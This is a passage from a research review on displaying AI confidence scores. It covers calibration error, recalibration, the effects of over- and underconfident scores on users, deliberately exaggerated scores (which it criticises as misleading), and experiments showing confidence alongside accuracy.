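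This definition also makes a gap between the two groups of cases almost inevitable. A person who follows high-confidence advice and ignores low-confidence advice will improve on the first group, where the high-confidence advice is always right. On the second group the same person can only lose, because the high-confidence advice there is always wrong. The result shows that the labels influenced people. It does not show whether people were better off with labels than without, because everyone saw them. (Whether people can learn to correct for misleading scores is a separate question, which *Learning to Trust* (2026) investigates.)

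*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, published between January 2023 and June 2025, on how design affects users' trust. Twenty concerned explanations and only three concerned confidence, all using simulated systems. One of the three varied numerical scores, another varied wording a chatbot might use, such as "I'm not sure, but…", and the third compared right and wrong answers with and without expressions of confidence. Abramson and colleagues conclude that the effect of showing confidence on trust depends on how well that confidence matches the system's accuracy.

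The review understates how much research exists. It covers studies of trust in AI that matched particular search terms. Its three confidence studies do not include the vehicle experiment or the three-classifier experiment, although both appeared in the same period. Abramson and colleagues also note that none of the three studies compared different ways of showing confidence. They call for such comparisons, though Bartlett and McCarley had already made one in 2019.

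## When the displayed confidence is wrong

A system is overconfident if its confidence scores are higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if they are lower. A phishing detector that reports 90% confidence on a group of verdicts and is right on 70% of them is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern neural networks are well known for overconfidence, and that language models can also give wrong answers with high confidence.

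### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far a system's scores are from its results is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the outputs into groups, or bins, by confidence score and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of outputs in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The vertical bars mean that a gap counts as positive in either direction. Suppose a phishing detector has judged 100 websites:

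| Bin | Websites | Average confidence | Right verdicts | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 60% | 14 | 70% | 10 points too low |
| Middle | 30 | 80% | 24 | 80% | None |
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points too high |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 9.5 points. Comparing the detector's average confidence (83.5%) with its overall accuracy (78%) gives a gap of only 5.5 points, because underconfidence in the low bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the high bin. Even 9.5 points understates the problem for a user who acts only on high scores, where the gap is 15 points.

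Developers can often correct such errors without retraining the system. One method is isotonic regression, in which they use past results to replace each confidence score with the accuracy observed at that score, without letting a higher score end up below a lower one. When Nizri and colleagues applied it to a neural network that forecasts rain, the calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while accuracy stayed just under 80%.

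In the phishing example, the method would replace 60% with 70% and 95% with 80%. The calibration error on these data would then be zero, but 80 of the 100 websites would have the same score.

### Calibrated scores that don't help users choose

The detector would also be perfectly calibrated if it gave all 100 verdicts a score of 78%, but that score would help users no more than the 15% shown on every warning in the first section. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on some datasets, where a model's confidence matched its accuracy on average but barely differed between right and wrong predictions.

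The AUC measures discrimination, separately from calibration. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, a detector that gives every verdict the same score has an AUC of 50%. The detector in the table has an AUC of about 55% before and after the correction, so fixing its calibration does not help users pick out its mistakes.

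Confidence can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers but be terribly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. A user who knew that 99% meant a wrong answer would never accept one, but a newcomer would accept everything. Discrimination is usually harder to improve than calibration, since according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) it typically requires changes to a model's architecture or training.

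### Scores that are too high or too low

In two experiments, Jingshu Li, Yang and colleagues tested how miscalibrated confidence scores affect users. They first described the experiments in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which they later retitled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*.

In the first experiment, 126 people judged whether each of 30 photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After answering, they saw a simulated AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People without the AI's help were right on about 65% of such photographs.

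Before the main task, participants practised on 10 photographs without learning the right answers, then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of the group with the underconfident AI and 26% of the group with the overconfident AI chose correctly, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Most thought the confidence scores were appropriate, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants could hardly have done better, because even someone who knew all the right answers couldn't reliably tell 70% accuracy from 80% after 10 photographs.

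The confidence scores still affected participants' decisions. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 57% of the time if its confidence was calibrated, 70% if it was overconfident and 40% if it was underconfident. Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, but by only 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

In the experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, "calibrated" means only that the AI's average confidence matched its average accuracy. Individual scores could vary by up to 15 points around that average, and the paper does not report whether the AI was right more often on photographs with higher scores. The experiment therefore tests the general level of the scores, not how well they separated good advice from bad.

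### When users know that the scores are wrong

The second experiment repeated the first with another 126 people, who received help during the practice stage. They read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end saw the AI's accuracy and their own.

This time, 74% of the group with the overconfident AI and 76% of the group with the underconfident one described it correctly. This is weak evidence that people can learn to detect miscalibration, because participants had read the answer on screen a few minutes earlier.

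Trust fell in both groups compared with the first experiment. With the overconfident AI, trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and trust in its confidence scores fell from 4.9 to 4.2. Some of this drop was reasonable, since participants learned that an AI with an average confidence of 80% was right only 70% of the time. But trust in the underconfident AI's predictions also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, although participants learned that it was more accurate than its scores suggested. Trust in the calibrated AI, which was exactly as accurate, hardly changed. Participants seem to have trusted the predictions less because they were warned about the confidence scores.

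The effect on decisions is easiest to see in numbers of answers. Jingshu Li and colleagues report a "disuse rate" of 73% even for the calibrated AI, but this rate appears to count every right recommendation that a participant didn't switch to, including those that matched their first answer. On that reading, the published averages imply the following results per person over 30 photographs:

| AI's confidence | Extra information | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
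|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Calibrated | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Too high | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Too low | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Calibrated | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Too high | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

When participants did not know whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, the overconfident AI corrected as many of their mistakes as the calibrated one but led them to abandon more right answers. The underconfident AI led them to abandon fewer right answers but corrected fewer mistakes. When participants knew that the AI was overconfident, they switched to its answer in 46% of disagreements instead of 70%. They abandoned fewer right answers but also corrected fewer of their own mistakes, so their net gain did not improve significantly. Knowing that the AI was underconfident did not significantly change any measure of reliance.

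If the wrong scores were always 10 points too high or too low, participants could have corrected them by subtracting or adding 10, but they did not know the size of the error. The statement may have misled them about it, because its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time. Jingshu Li and colleagues suggest that people see an AI's overconfidence as arrogance and its underconfidence as a lack of skill, as they would in a coworker. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, or separate the effect of the statement from that of the feedback. The comparison with the first experiment is also not between randomly assigned groups.

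Wrong scores may also affect how confident users are in themselves. A later experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (Jingshu Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that users' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. Feedback on whether decisions were right reduced the effect. This shift in users' confidence makes the acceptance rule less reliable, because the display influences both confidence levels that users compare.

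### Unfamiliar inputs

Recalibration uses past results, so it can't reliably correct the scores for inputs unlike any the system has processed. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, explain that traditional classifiers work under a closed-world assumption, treating every input as if it belongs to a category in the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide 100% between the two. Given a photograph of a squirrel, it may answer "cat" with 95% confidence because the squirrel looks much more like a cat than a dog. A phishing detector can make the same kind of mistake with a new type of scam.

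Calibrated classification models do not make this assumption. Many estimate how far an input lies outside the training data and report low confidence when the estimated distance is large, so that a person can take over. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which people performed better and decided faster with calibrated models than with traditional ones.

Their own experiment tested whether it matters which errors a model flags. The 130 participants checked a model's labels on sets of 15 animal photographs, with 18 seconds per set. They knew that the model had learned only cats and dogs. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant lower confidence. Five labels in each set were wrong, and all five had yellow borders. For one group, the errors were cats labelled as dogs or the reverse, and for the other, they were squirrels and other small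 mammals labelled as cats or dogs.

| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the model works (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Errors corrected, of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

The first row is a measure of the process basis of trust. Participants who saw the model fail on squirrels could tell why it was unsure, while those who saw it fail on cats and dogs had to guess, and mentioned lighting, breed and camera angle. People can therefore learn something about how a system works from a confidence display, even though it mainly describes performance. But the evidence is weak, because Harris and colleagues compared the groups on four attitudes and found a difference only on this one (p = 0.039), which would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The groups did not differ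 significantly in their ratings of the model's performance and purpose, or in their willingness to rely on it.

Harris and colleagues expected participants to correct more errors when the errors were on unfamiliar animals, but participants corrected fewer. The researchers suggest that these participants either became complacent because the flags made sense or traded accuracy for speed, but warn that the difference is small and may be due to chance.

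The flags also marked every error, which made them far better than any real model could produce. Even so, some participants ignored the colours and checked all 15 photographs. The experiment had no group without flags, so it can't show how much flagging unfamiliar inputs helps.

### Are calibrated scores the best ones to show?

Some researchers argue that calibration is not enough, because people do not take probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues use its standard formula, in which p is the displayed probability:

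perceived probability = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Earlier researchers estimated γ = 0.71 for people in the United States. At that value, a displayed 90% has the effect of about 79%, and a displayed 10% has the effect of about 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore propose calibrating the scores and then exaggerating them, so that users perceive the calibrated number. The system would display a real chance of 80% as roughly 90%.

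Two experiments compared how people responded to uncalibrated, calibrated and exaggerated probabilities, with a different group seeing each kind. In one, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Participants in both experiments learned the outcome of each case.

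Calibration alone did not raise reported trust, and people's decisions followed the calibrated predictions about as closely as the uncalibrated ones. Exaggerating the calibrated scores did not raise trust either, but decisions correlated more strongly with the exaggerated scores than with the plain calibrated ones.

However, correlation is a poor test of calibration. If every score is 10 points too high, the correlation between scores and decisions can stay the same, so this measure could miss the kind of harm Jingshu Li and colleagues found. A stronger correlation also does not necessarily mean better decisions. Whether to cancel a picnic at a 40% chance of rain depends on personal preference, and Nizri and colleagues do not report whether the exaggerated scores led to better choices about loans. Spreading the displayed numbers further apart may also strengthen the correlation regardless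 of prospect theory, because it makes differences between cases easier to see.

### Deliberately adjusted scores

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) measured whether decisions improved. Participants placed a marker on a scale between two answers, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move the marker. The tasks were to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment and a person's income level. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 7.4 points.

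The researchers first used data from 246 people to build a statistical model of how users respond to advice. It predicts whether a person will react at all, which happened about half the time, and how far they will then move. They used the model to find the display that should make final answers most accurate:

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α × L + β))

Here L is the original confidence converted to log-odds, α controls how quickly the displayed confidence rises with L, and β sets its minimum. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence equals the original, while with β = 1 it is never below 73%. The adjustment never changes the recommended answer. The best settings made the advice look more confident than it was.

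In a new experiment, 50 people per task saw either the original or the adjusted scores, and accuracy improved more with the adjusted scores on nearly all the tasks. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of the tasks in the UK, final accuracy with the adjusted scores was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* quotes Zou's conclusion that uncalibrated AI "ends up being more beneficial for the human user".

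That conclusion is too general. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while people alone were right 64% to 73%. People should have followed the advice on most questions, and anything that made them do so more often would have helped. In the simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the benefit shrank from 3.1 percentage points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. In the city experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, where the AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people alone, overconfidence reduced the benefit of the advice. The two results are compatible if inflated confidence helps people who rely too little on a much better adviser and harms people whose own judgement is nearly as good.

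The main objection is that adjusted scores misstate the evidence. A doctor who sees "95%" when the real figure is 80% may skip a test they would otherwise have ordered. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead users and say their method is not suitable for practical use. Jingshu Li and colleagues warn that a company could use the same technique to serve its own interests by steering people into choices that harm them. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerated confidence may make people accept wrong advice when the stakes are high. Their puzzle experiment also suggests that users would not protect themselves from exaggerated confidence. Participants rated high-confidence advice 0.6 points more useful than low-confidence advice on a four-point scale, but rated advice only 0.1 points more useful when its confidence matched its correctness.

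Adjustment also has practical problems. It suits the average user, so it will mislead anyone who already gives the scores the right weight. Raising the minimum also removes the low scores that a capable user could use to decide when to overrule the system. Participants did not find out whether the advice was right, so they had no chance to notice the exaggeration. People who did notice might discount the scores, or lose trust in the answers as well, as they did in the second city experiment.

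Telling users that the system is more accurate than they are would be an honest alternative, but it may not be enough. In their first study, Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, and many still made little use of it.

### Calibrating scores for the person using them

A third position is that scores should be truthful but fitted to what the user already believes. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that perfectly calibrated scores can keep even a rational user from making the best decisions. It assumes that such a user never becomes less ready to act when their own confidence or the system's goes up.

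Suppose a detector displays either a 40% or a 60% chance that a website is fake, and the user either does or doesn't find the site suspicious. The table shows the actual share of websites that are fake in each of the four combinations. Each combination has the same number of websites.

| Displayed chance that the site is fake | User is suspicious | User isn't suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 10% |
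| 60% | 45% | 75% |

The scores are calibrated because each row averages to the displayed figure. The user's suspicions are also informative, since 57.5% of the suspicious sites are fake, compared with 42.5% of the others. To be right most often, the user should leave the site in the 70% and 75% cases and stay in the other two, which gives the right decision 72.5% of the time. But this strategy requires leaving a suspicious site when the score is 40% and staying on one when it is 60%, which makes no sense to someone who sees only the scores. A user who never becomes less cautious as the score rises can be right at most 70% of the time.

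Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to fix this by calibrating the scores separately for each level of user confidence. The detector would then display 70%, 10%, 45% or 75%, and a user who left every site with a score above 50% would make the best decisions. These scores are accurate, unlike the adjusted scores of Vodrahalli and colleagues.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three of the groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards people saw, so that people's own confidence fitted the AI's well in two groups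 and poorly in the third. When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the two groups with a good fit were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than those in the third.

Fit may not be the only reason for this difference. In the group with a poor fit, the visible cards misled participants in the same direction as the AI's score. When the score understated how many cards in the pile were red, the visible cards tended to understate it too. An AI can do little to correct a user who shares its errors, as in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

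The fourth group provides a fairer test of the remedy, because its members saw cards chosen in the same misleading way but received recalibrated scores. They ended up with the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often than people with the original scores. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer recalibration with more data. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) later showed theoretically that perfect alignment between the two kinds of confidence can also speed up learning how best to combine them.

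The method also requires the system to know how confident the user is before it displays a score. A hospital could ask doctors to record a first opinion, but a browser warning has to appear before the user has formed one.

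## Showing confidence and accuracy together

A decision aid's user may read its overall accuracy in the instructions and then see a confidence score beside each output. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, note that ordinary users increasingly see several kinds of performance information at once because of legal requirements and design guidelines. Most experiments on the subject vary only one of these kinds.

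Accuracy and confidence should each affect how a user reads the other. When a phishing detector's confidence scores average 90%, a score of 90% is believable if the detector is right 90% of the time, but much less so if it is right 60% of the time. A detector that is "80% accurate" may be right on 80% of every kind of website, or on 95% of one half and 65% of the other, and good confidence scores would help the user tell which.

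### A correction that needs both figures

Sometimes confidence and accuracy figures are useful only when shown together. Suppose a detector sorts websites into two equal-sized groups by confidence, and its confidence scores are 10 points too high in both groups.

| | Higher-confidence half | Lower-confidence half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Detector's accuracy | 85% | 65% | 75% |
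| User's accuracy alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A user who sees only the scores will accept every verdict, because 95% and 75% are both higher than 70%. A user who sees only the overall accuracy of 75% will do the same, so both will be right on 75% of the websites.

A user who sees both confidence and accuracy can subtract the 10-point difference between average confidence (85%) and overall accuracy (75%) from each confidence score. The corrected scores are 85% and 65%, so this user accepts the verdicts in the first group and relies on their own judgement in the second. They are right on (85% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 77.5% of the websites. Two experiments that each showed one of these figures without the other would miss this gain, even if every participant reasoned perfectly.

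The subtraction works only if both averages describe the same websites. Suppose another detector is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence and accuracy both averaged 85% in testing. A user who visits harder websites may see confidence scores that average 75%, and the detector will classify 75% of those websites correctly. If the user compares their average confidence score of 75% with the stated accuracy of 85%, they will conclude that the detector is underconfident, add 10 points to every score and trust it too much.

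A developer who knew about the 10-point error could also correct the scores before displaying them, which would spare users the arithmetic. This is better when the developer has suitable data and is willing to use it. An accuracy figure is still useful when a vendor has not corrected the scores, or when the system starts processing unfamiliar cases. A recent tally of results can then show that the scores have become too high.

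People may not correct for an AI's overconfidence even when they have the information to do so. In the second city-photograph experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, participants who learned that the AI was overconfident mostly just relied on it less.

### When an average correction fails

Now suppose that the detector's scores are right for one group and far too high for the other.

| | Higher-confidence half | Lower-confidence half | Average |
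|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Detector's accuracy | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| User's accuracy alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The average confidence is again 10 points above the overall accuracy. But if the user subtracts 10 points from each score, the results are 85% and 75%, so the user still accepts all of the detector's answers and is right on 80% of the websites. The best policy is to overrule the detector in the second group, which would raise the user's accuracy to 82.5%.

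The user needs to see the accuracy at each confidence level. The second detector, for example, is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, but 65% of the time when it reports 85%. Adding the expected calibration error, a standard measure of calibration, would not help because it averages the errors across confidence levels. It is 10 points for both detectors, although the first is off by 10 points at each level and the second by 0 and 20.

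Measuring accuracy at each confidence level takes more data than measuring overall accuracy. To estimate an accuracy of 65% to within 5 percentage points either way, a developer needs about 350 results at one confidence level. A developer can collect these in testing, but a user would need a long time to do so. Once the developer has the results, they can simply display 65% instead of the system's original confidence of 85%.

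The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiment had this kind of information, because they had learned how often the aid was right at each confidence level. The labels had no detectable benefit, but the possible gain was about as small as in these examples.

### Learning the correction from results

Users who find out whether each output was right can learn what confidence scores mean without seeing any accuracy figure. *Learning to Trust* tested how well 200 people do this. On each of 50 trials, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged more numerous and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right.

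The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the level and direction of its confidence scores differed. In the overconfident group, for example, its confidence was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best strategy was to believe it only when its confidence was above roughly 75%.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
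|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. Participants who saw scores that were too high believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the participants who saw them were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

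The researchers describe this learning with a formula that converts a displayed confidence, c, into the accuracy the user expects, v:

ln[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what the user expected. The model reproduced 75% of participants' judgements. At the start, people typically treated a score of 50% as about 65%.

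The formula could correct either phishing detector, with b close to 0 and w about 0.6 for the first, and b about −2.7 and w about 1.9 for the second. A user who could learn both values from results would not need a separate accuracy figure.

However, the experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. In the phishing examples, right and wrong verdicts have the same scores, so users have to notice a difference in how often each score is right. Participants also had no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's, and they got feedback after every trial. Where feedback is rare, an accuracy figure may be the only evidence users have that the scores are wrong.

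### Eight versions of a dating adviser

Rechkemmer and Yin varied confidence and accuracy together in an experiment with 1,224 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used the speed-dating task from Yin and colleagues' study of accuracy alone, in which each person made 40 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the model's. This time, people also saw the model's confidence and rated how likely each of its predictions was to be right.

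The researchers varied three things, each at two levels, which made eight conditions:

- The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%.
- The observed accuracy over the first 20 dates was 55% or 95% (11 or 19 right).
- The confidence scores were all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%.

Participants saw the model's stated accuracy beside every prediction. After the first 20 dates, they also saw how accurate they and the model had been on those dates. They got no further feedback in the second half. There, the models in all eight conditions made the same predictions, 16 of which were right.

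Rechkemmer and Yin used four measures of trust. Belief is the average probability participants gave that the model's predictions were right. Agreement is measured by the agreement fraction, and switching by the switch fraction. For reported trust, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model in each half. They gave both ratings at the end, so later events could have influenced their rating for the first half.

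The table shows the effect of raising each indicator from its low to its high level, using estimates from Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement. The numbers are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Parentheses mark estimates whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Stage | Indicator raised | Belief | Agreement | Switching | Reported trust |
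|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, model right on 55% | Confidence | 0.72 | (0.12) | (0.15) | (0.00) |
| | Stated accuracy | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| First half, model right on 95% | Confidence | 0.47 | (0.16) | (0.06) | (0.01) |
| | Stated accuracy | 0.29 | (0.15) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Second half | Confidence | 0.56 | (0.06) | (0.04) | (0.02) |
| | Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | (0.10) |
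| | Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The model's confidence affected participants' belief that its predictions were right, but had little or no effect on anything else. In the first half, participants whose model was right 55% of the time rated its predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right if its confidence was high. This is modest, given that the midpoints of the two ranges of confidence scores were 25 points apart. Stated accuracy had a smaller effect on belief but a more consistent one on behaviour and reported trust. Once participants had seen how the model performed, observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching and reported trust.

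Some of the indicators also interacted. High confidence raised belief more when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, as if people took high confidence scores more seriously from a model with good test results. This held in both halves, although one of the two first-half estimates had an interval that just included zero. In the second half, higher stated accuracy increased switching and reported trust only if observed accuracy was also high, much as Yin and colleagues had found. No interaction between confidence and observed accuracy was significant, so there is no clear sign that a poor record made people discount high confidence scores.

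Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also offer an explanation for why confidence affected belief but not switching. Participants rated their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score, so the score they had just seen may have served as an anchor. Belief may also have to cross some threshold before people give up their own answer, in which case a small increase in belief would often not make them switch. Reported trust is a broader judgement of the model, which can reflect feelings such as surprise as well as beliefs about accuracy.

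They call people's heavy use of the observed accuracy potentially irrational because it came from only 20 dates. But 20 results could be strong evidence against the stated accuracy, as in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20 predictions.

The researchers had chosen the dates to produce these records, so the observed accuracy was a poor guide to the next 20 dates. On those 20, the model was right 80% of the time, and participants working alone were right about 63% of the time. Most people would have done best to accept all of the model's predictions, so those who relied on it less after seeing 55% accuracy were probably worse off.

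### Ignoring the scores or correcting them

The lack of an effect on switching in the second half could mean that participants ignored the confidence scores or that they corrected them perfectly. In both cases, they would switch equally often to a confident model and an unsure one with the same record. Perfect correction has this result because subtracting the gap between a model's average confidence and its observed accuracy leaves the same expected accuracy for both models.

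Rechkemmer and Yin raise both possibilities. Even after seeing the model's record, people still rated high-confidence predictions as more likely to be right, which counts against perfect correction. But if those ratings merely reflect anchoring, they are weak evidence of how people made their decisions.

Participants who corrected the scores could be distinguished from those who ignored them, because only the first group would switch more often when the model's score was higher. But this is hard to test with this design, because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones. The scores also carried little information about individual dates. Their correlation with whether the prediction was right was significant for only one of the four models (r = 0.64) and was between 0.18 and 0.28 for the others.

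The narrow ranges may also explain why confidence mattered less here than in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where people switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. Participants there saw both high and low confidence scores from the same model and could compare them. Rechkemmer and Yin propose that confidence has more influence when it is the only performance indicator on the screen. Their experiment can't test this because every condition showed both confidence and a stated accuracy.

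The experiment can't show whether a joint display improves calibration, because no group saw only one indicator and all four measures track only the level of trust, whether or not the model deserves it. It is good evidence of which figure affects people's trust more when they see both, at least in a low-stakes task that they do badly alone.

### Accurate and inaccurate models, confident and unsure

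A group that includes Capiola, Harris and Alarcon has also varied confidence and accuracy together, using the task in which people check a model's labels on photographs of animals. In a small 2024 experiment, 23 people each worked with four models. A yellow border marked low confidence, as in the experiment on unfamiliar animals.

| Model | Wrong labels, of 15 | Yellow borders, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
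| Accurate and confident | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate but unsure | 1 | 5 |
| Inaccurate and unsure | 5 | 5 |
| Inaccurate but confident | 5 | 1 |

Participants did about equally well with the two accurate models. With the inaccurate ones, they did significantly worse if the model was confident. They were also slowest to correct errors with the inaccurate but confident model.

Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, crossed the same two factors and added ratings of trust. In most comparisons, people trusted the inaccurate but confident model less than the others, found it less trustworthy, performed worse with it and took longer. Harris and colleagues conclude from this work that confidence matters little when a model performs well, but that users depend on confidence once performance drops.

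The counts in the table explain much of this difference. The inaccurate but confident model made five errors and marked at most one of them, so participants had to find at least four on their own in the 18 seconds they had for each set. With the inaccurate but unsure model, the yellow borders showed participants where to look. The accurate but unsure model placed at least four borders on correct labels, which gave participants more to check but did not hide any errors. The small experiment also had a scoring mistake in the inaccurate but confident condition, where participants lost credit on one set even if they had corrected the labels properly. With so few participants, this could have exaggerated the difference somewhat.

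Participants in the 2024 experiment never saw an accuracy figure for any model. They read beforehand that all four models performed well but imperfectly, and they learned how the models differed by checking labels and seeing their own results after each set. The experiment therefore crossed displayed confidence with *experienced* accuracy. Its results support the premise that the value of a confidence display depends on the system's accuracy, but they do not show that people do better when they see both confidence and accuracy figures.

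The three-classifier experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues has the same limitation. Showing the classifier's confidence helped with the best classifier and hurt with the worst, but participants learned from feedback how accurate their classifier was. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who don't see the classifier's confidence use a general strategy based on its overall accuracy, and so rely too much on a good classifier when they are sure of their own answer. They call for experiments that vary accuracy and calibration independently.

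### Overload and neglect

People who see both confidence and accuracy figures may find the combination confusing, or they may focus on one figure and neglect the other.

In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 participants told apart similar-looking animals and judged which of two photographs showed more people. Depending on the question, they saw no recommendation, a model's recommendation alone, or a recommendation with four short videos, which were either optional or required. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that type of question and its output for that question. For the animals, this output was the probability of each answer.

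The videos tended to make people follow both right and wrong recommendations more often. Compared with the recommendation alone, compulsory videos raised agreement by 8 percentage points on the crowd questions and by 3.7 points on the animal questions, though the second rise was not significant. None of the four kinds of information improved people's accuracy. Among people who watched the accuracy videos, trust did not rise with the reported accuracy, which ranged from 72% to 93%.

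The selection of questions made the accuracy figures misleading, so this is weaker evidence against showing more information than it first appears. Half of the recommendations each participant saw were wrong. A person who believed the model was right at least 72% of the time was often justified in following it, because people alone were right on 59% of the animal questions and 72% of the crowd questions. The videos also came as a set, so the experiment can't show what effect the accuracy and confidence information would have had without the two videos on design and data.

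Mathematical skill may affect who benefits. Some wrong recommendations about animals came with very low and nearly equal probabilities for the two answers, a clear sign of doubt. After watching the video with these probabilities, participants who had scored well on maths and logic questions tended to reject the recommendation more often, while those who had scored badly tended to accept it more often. Few of the differences were statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible, and comparing average confidence with overall accuracy is harder than noticing that two probabilities are almost equal.

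Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to a system's performance than to its confidence scores. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues had 74 people accept or reject a classifier's labels on 160 images, half of them cropped and blurred. Participants used four interfaces, one without confidence information and three that showed confidence as a percentage, a bar graph or a colour-coded category. Trust depended mainly on whether the classifier's labels were right. The confidence displays did not appear to increase trust, although participants typically preferred the interfaces that had them.

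This is only weak evidence of neglect, because a display that raised trust in correct labels and lowered it in incorrect ones could improve calibration without changing average trust. The near-zero effects of confidence on behaviour in the speed-dating experiment are more worrying, but they also have an alternative explanation.

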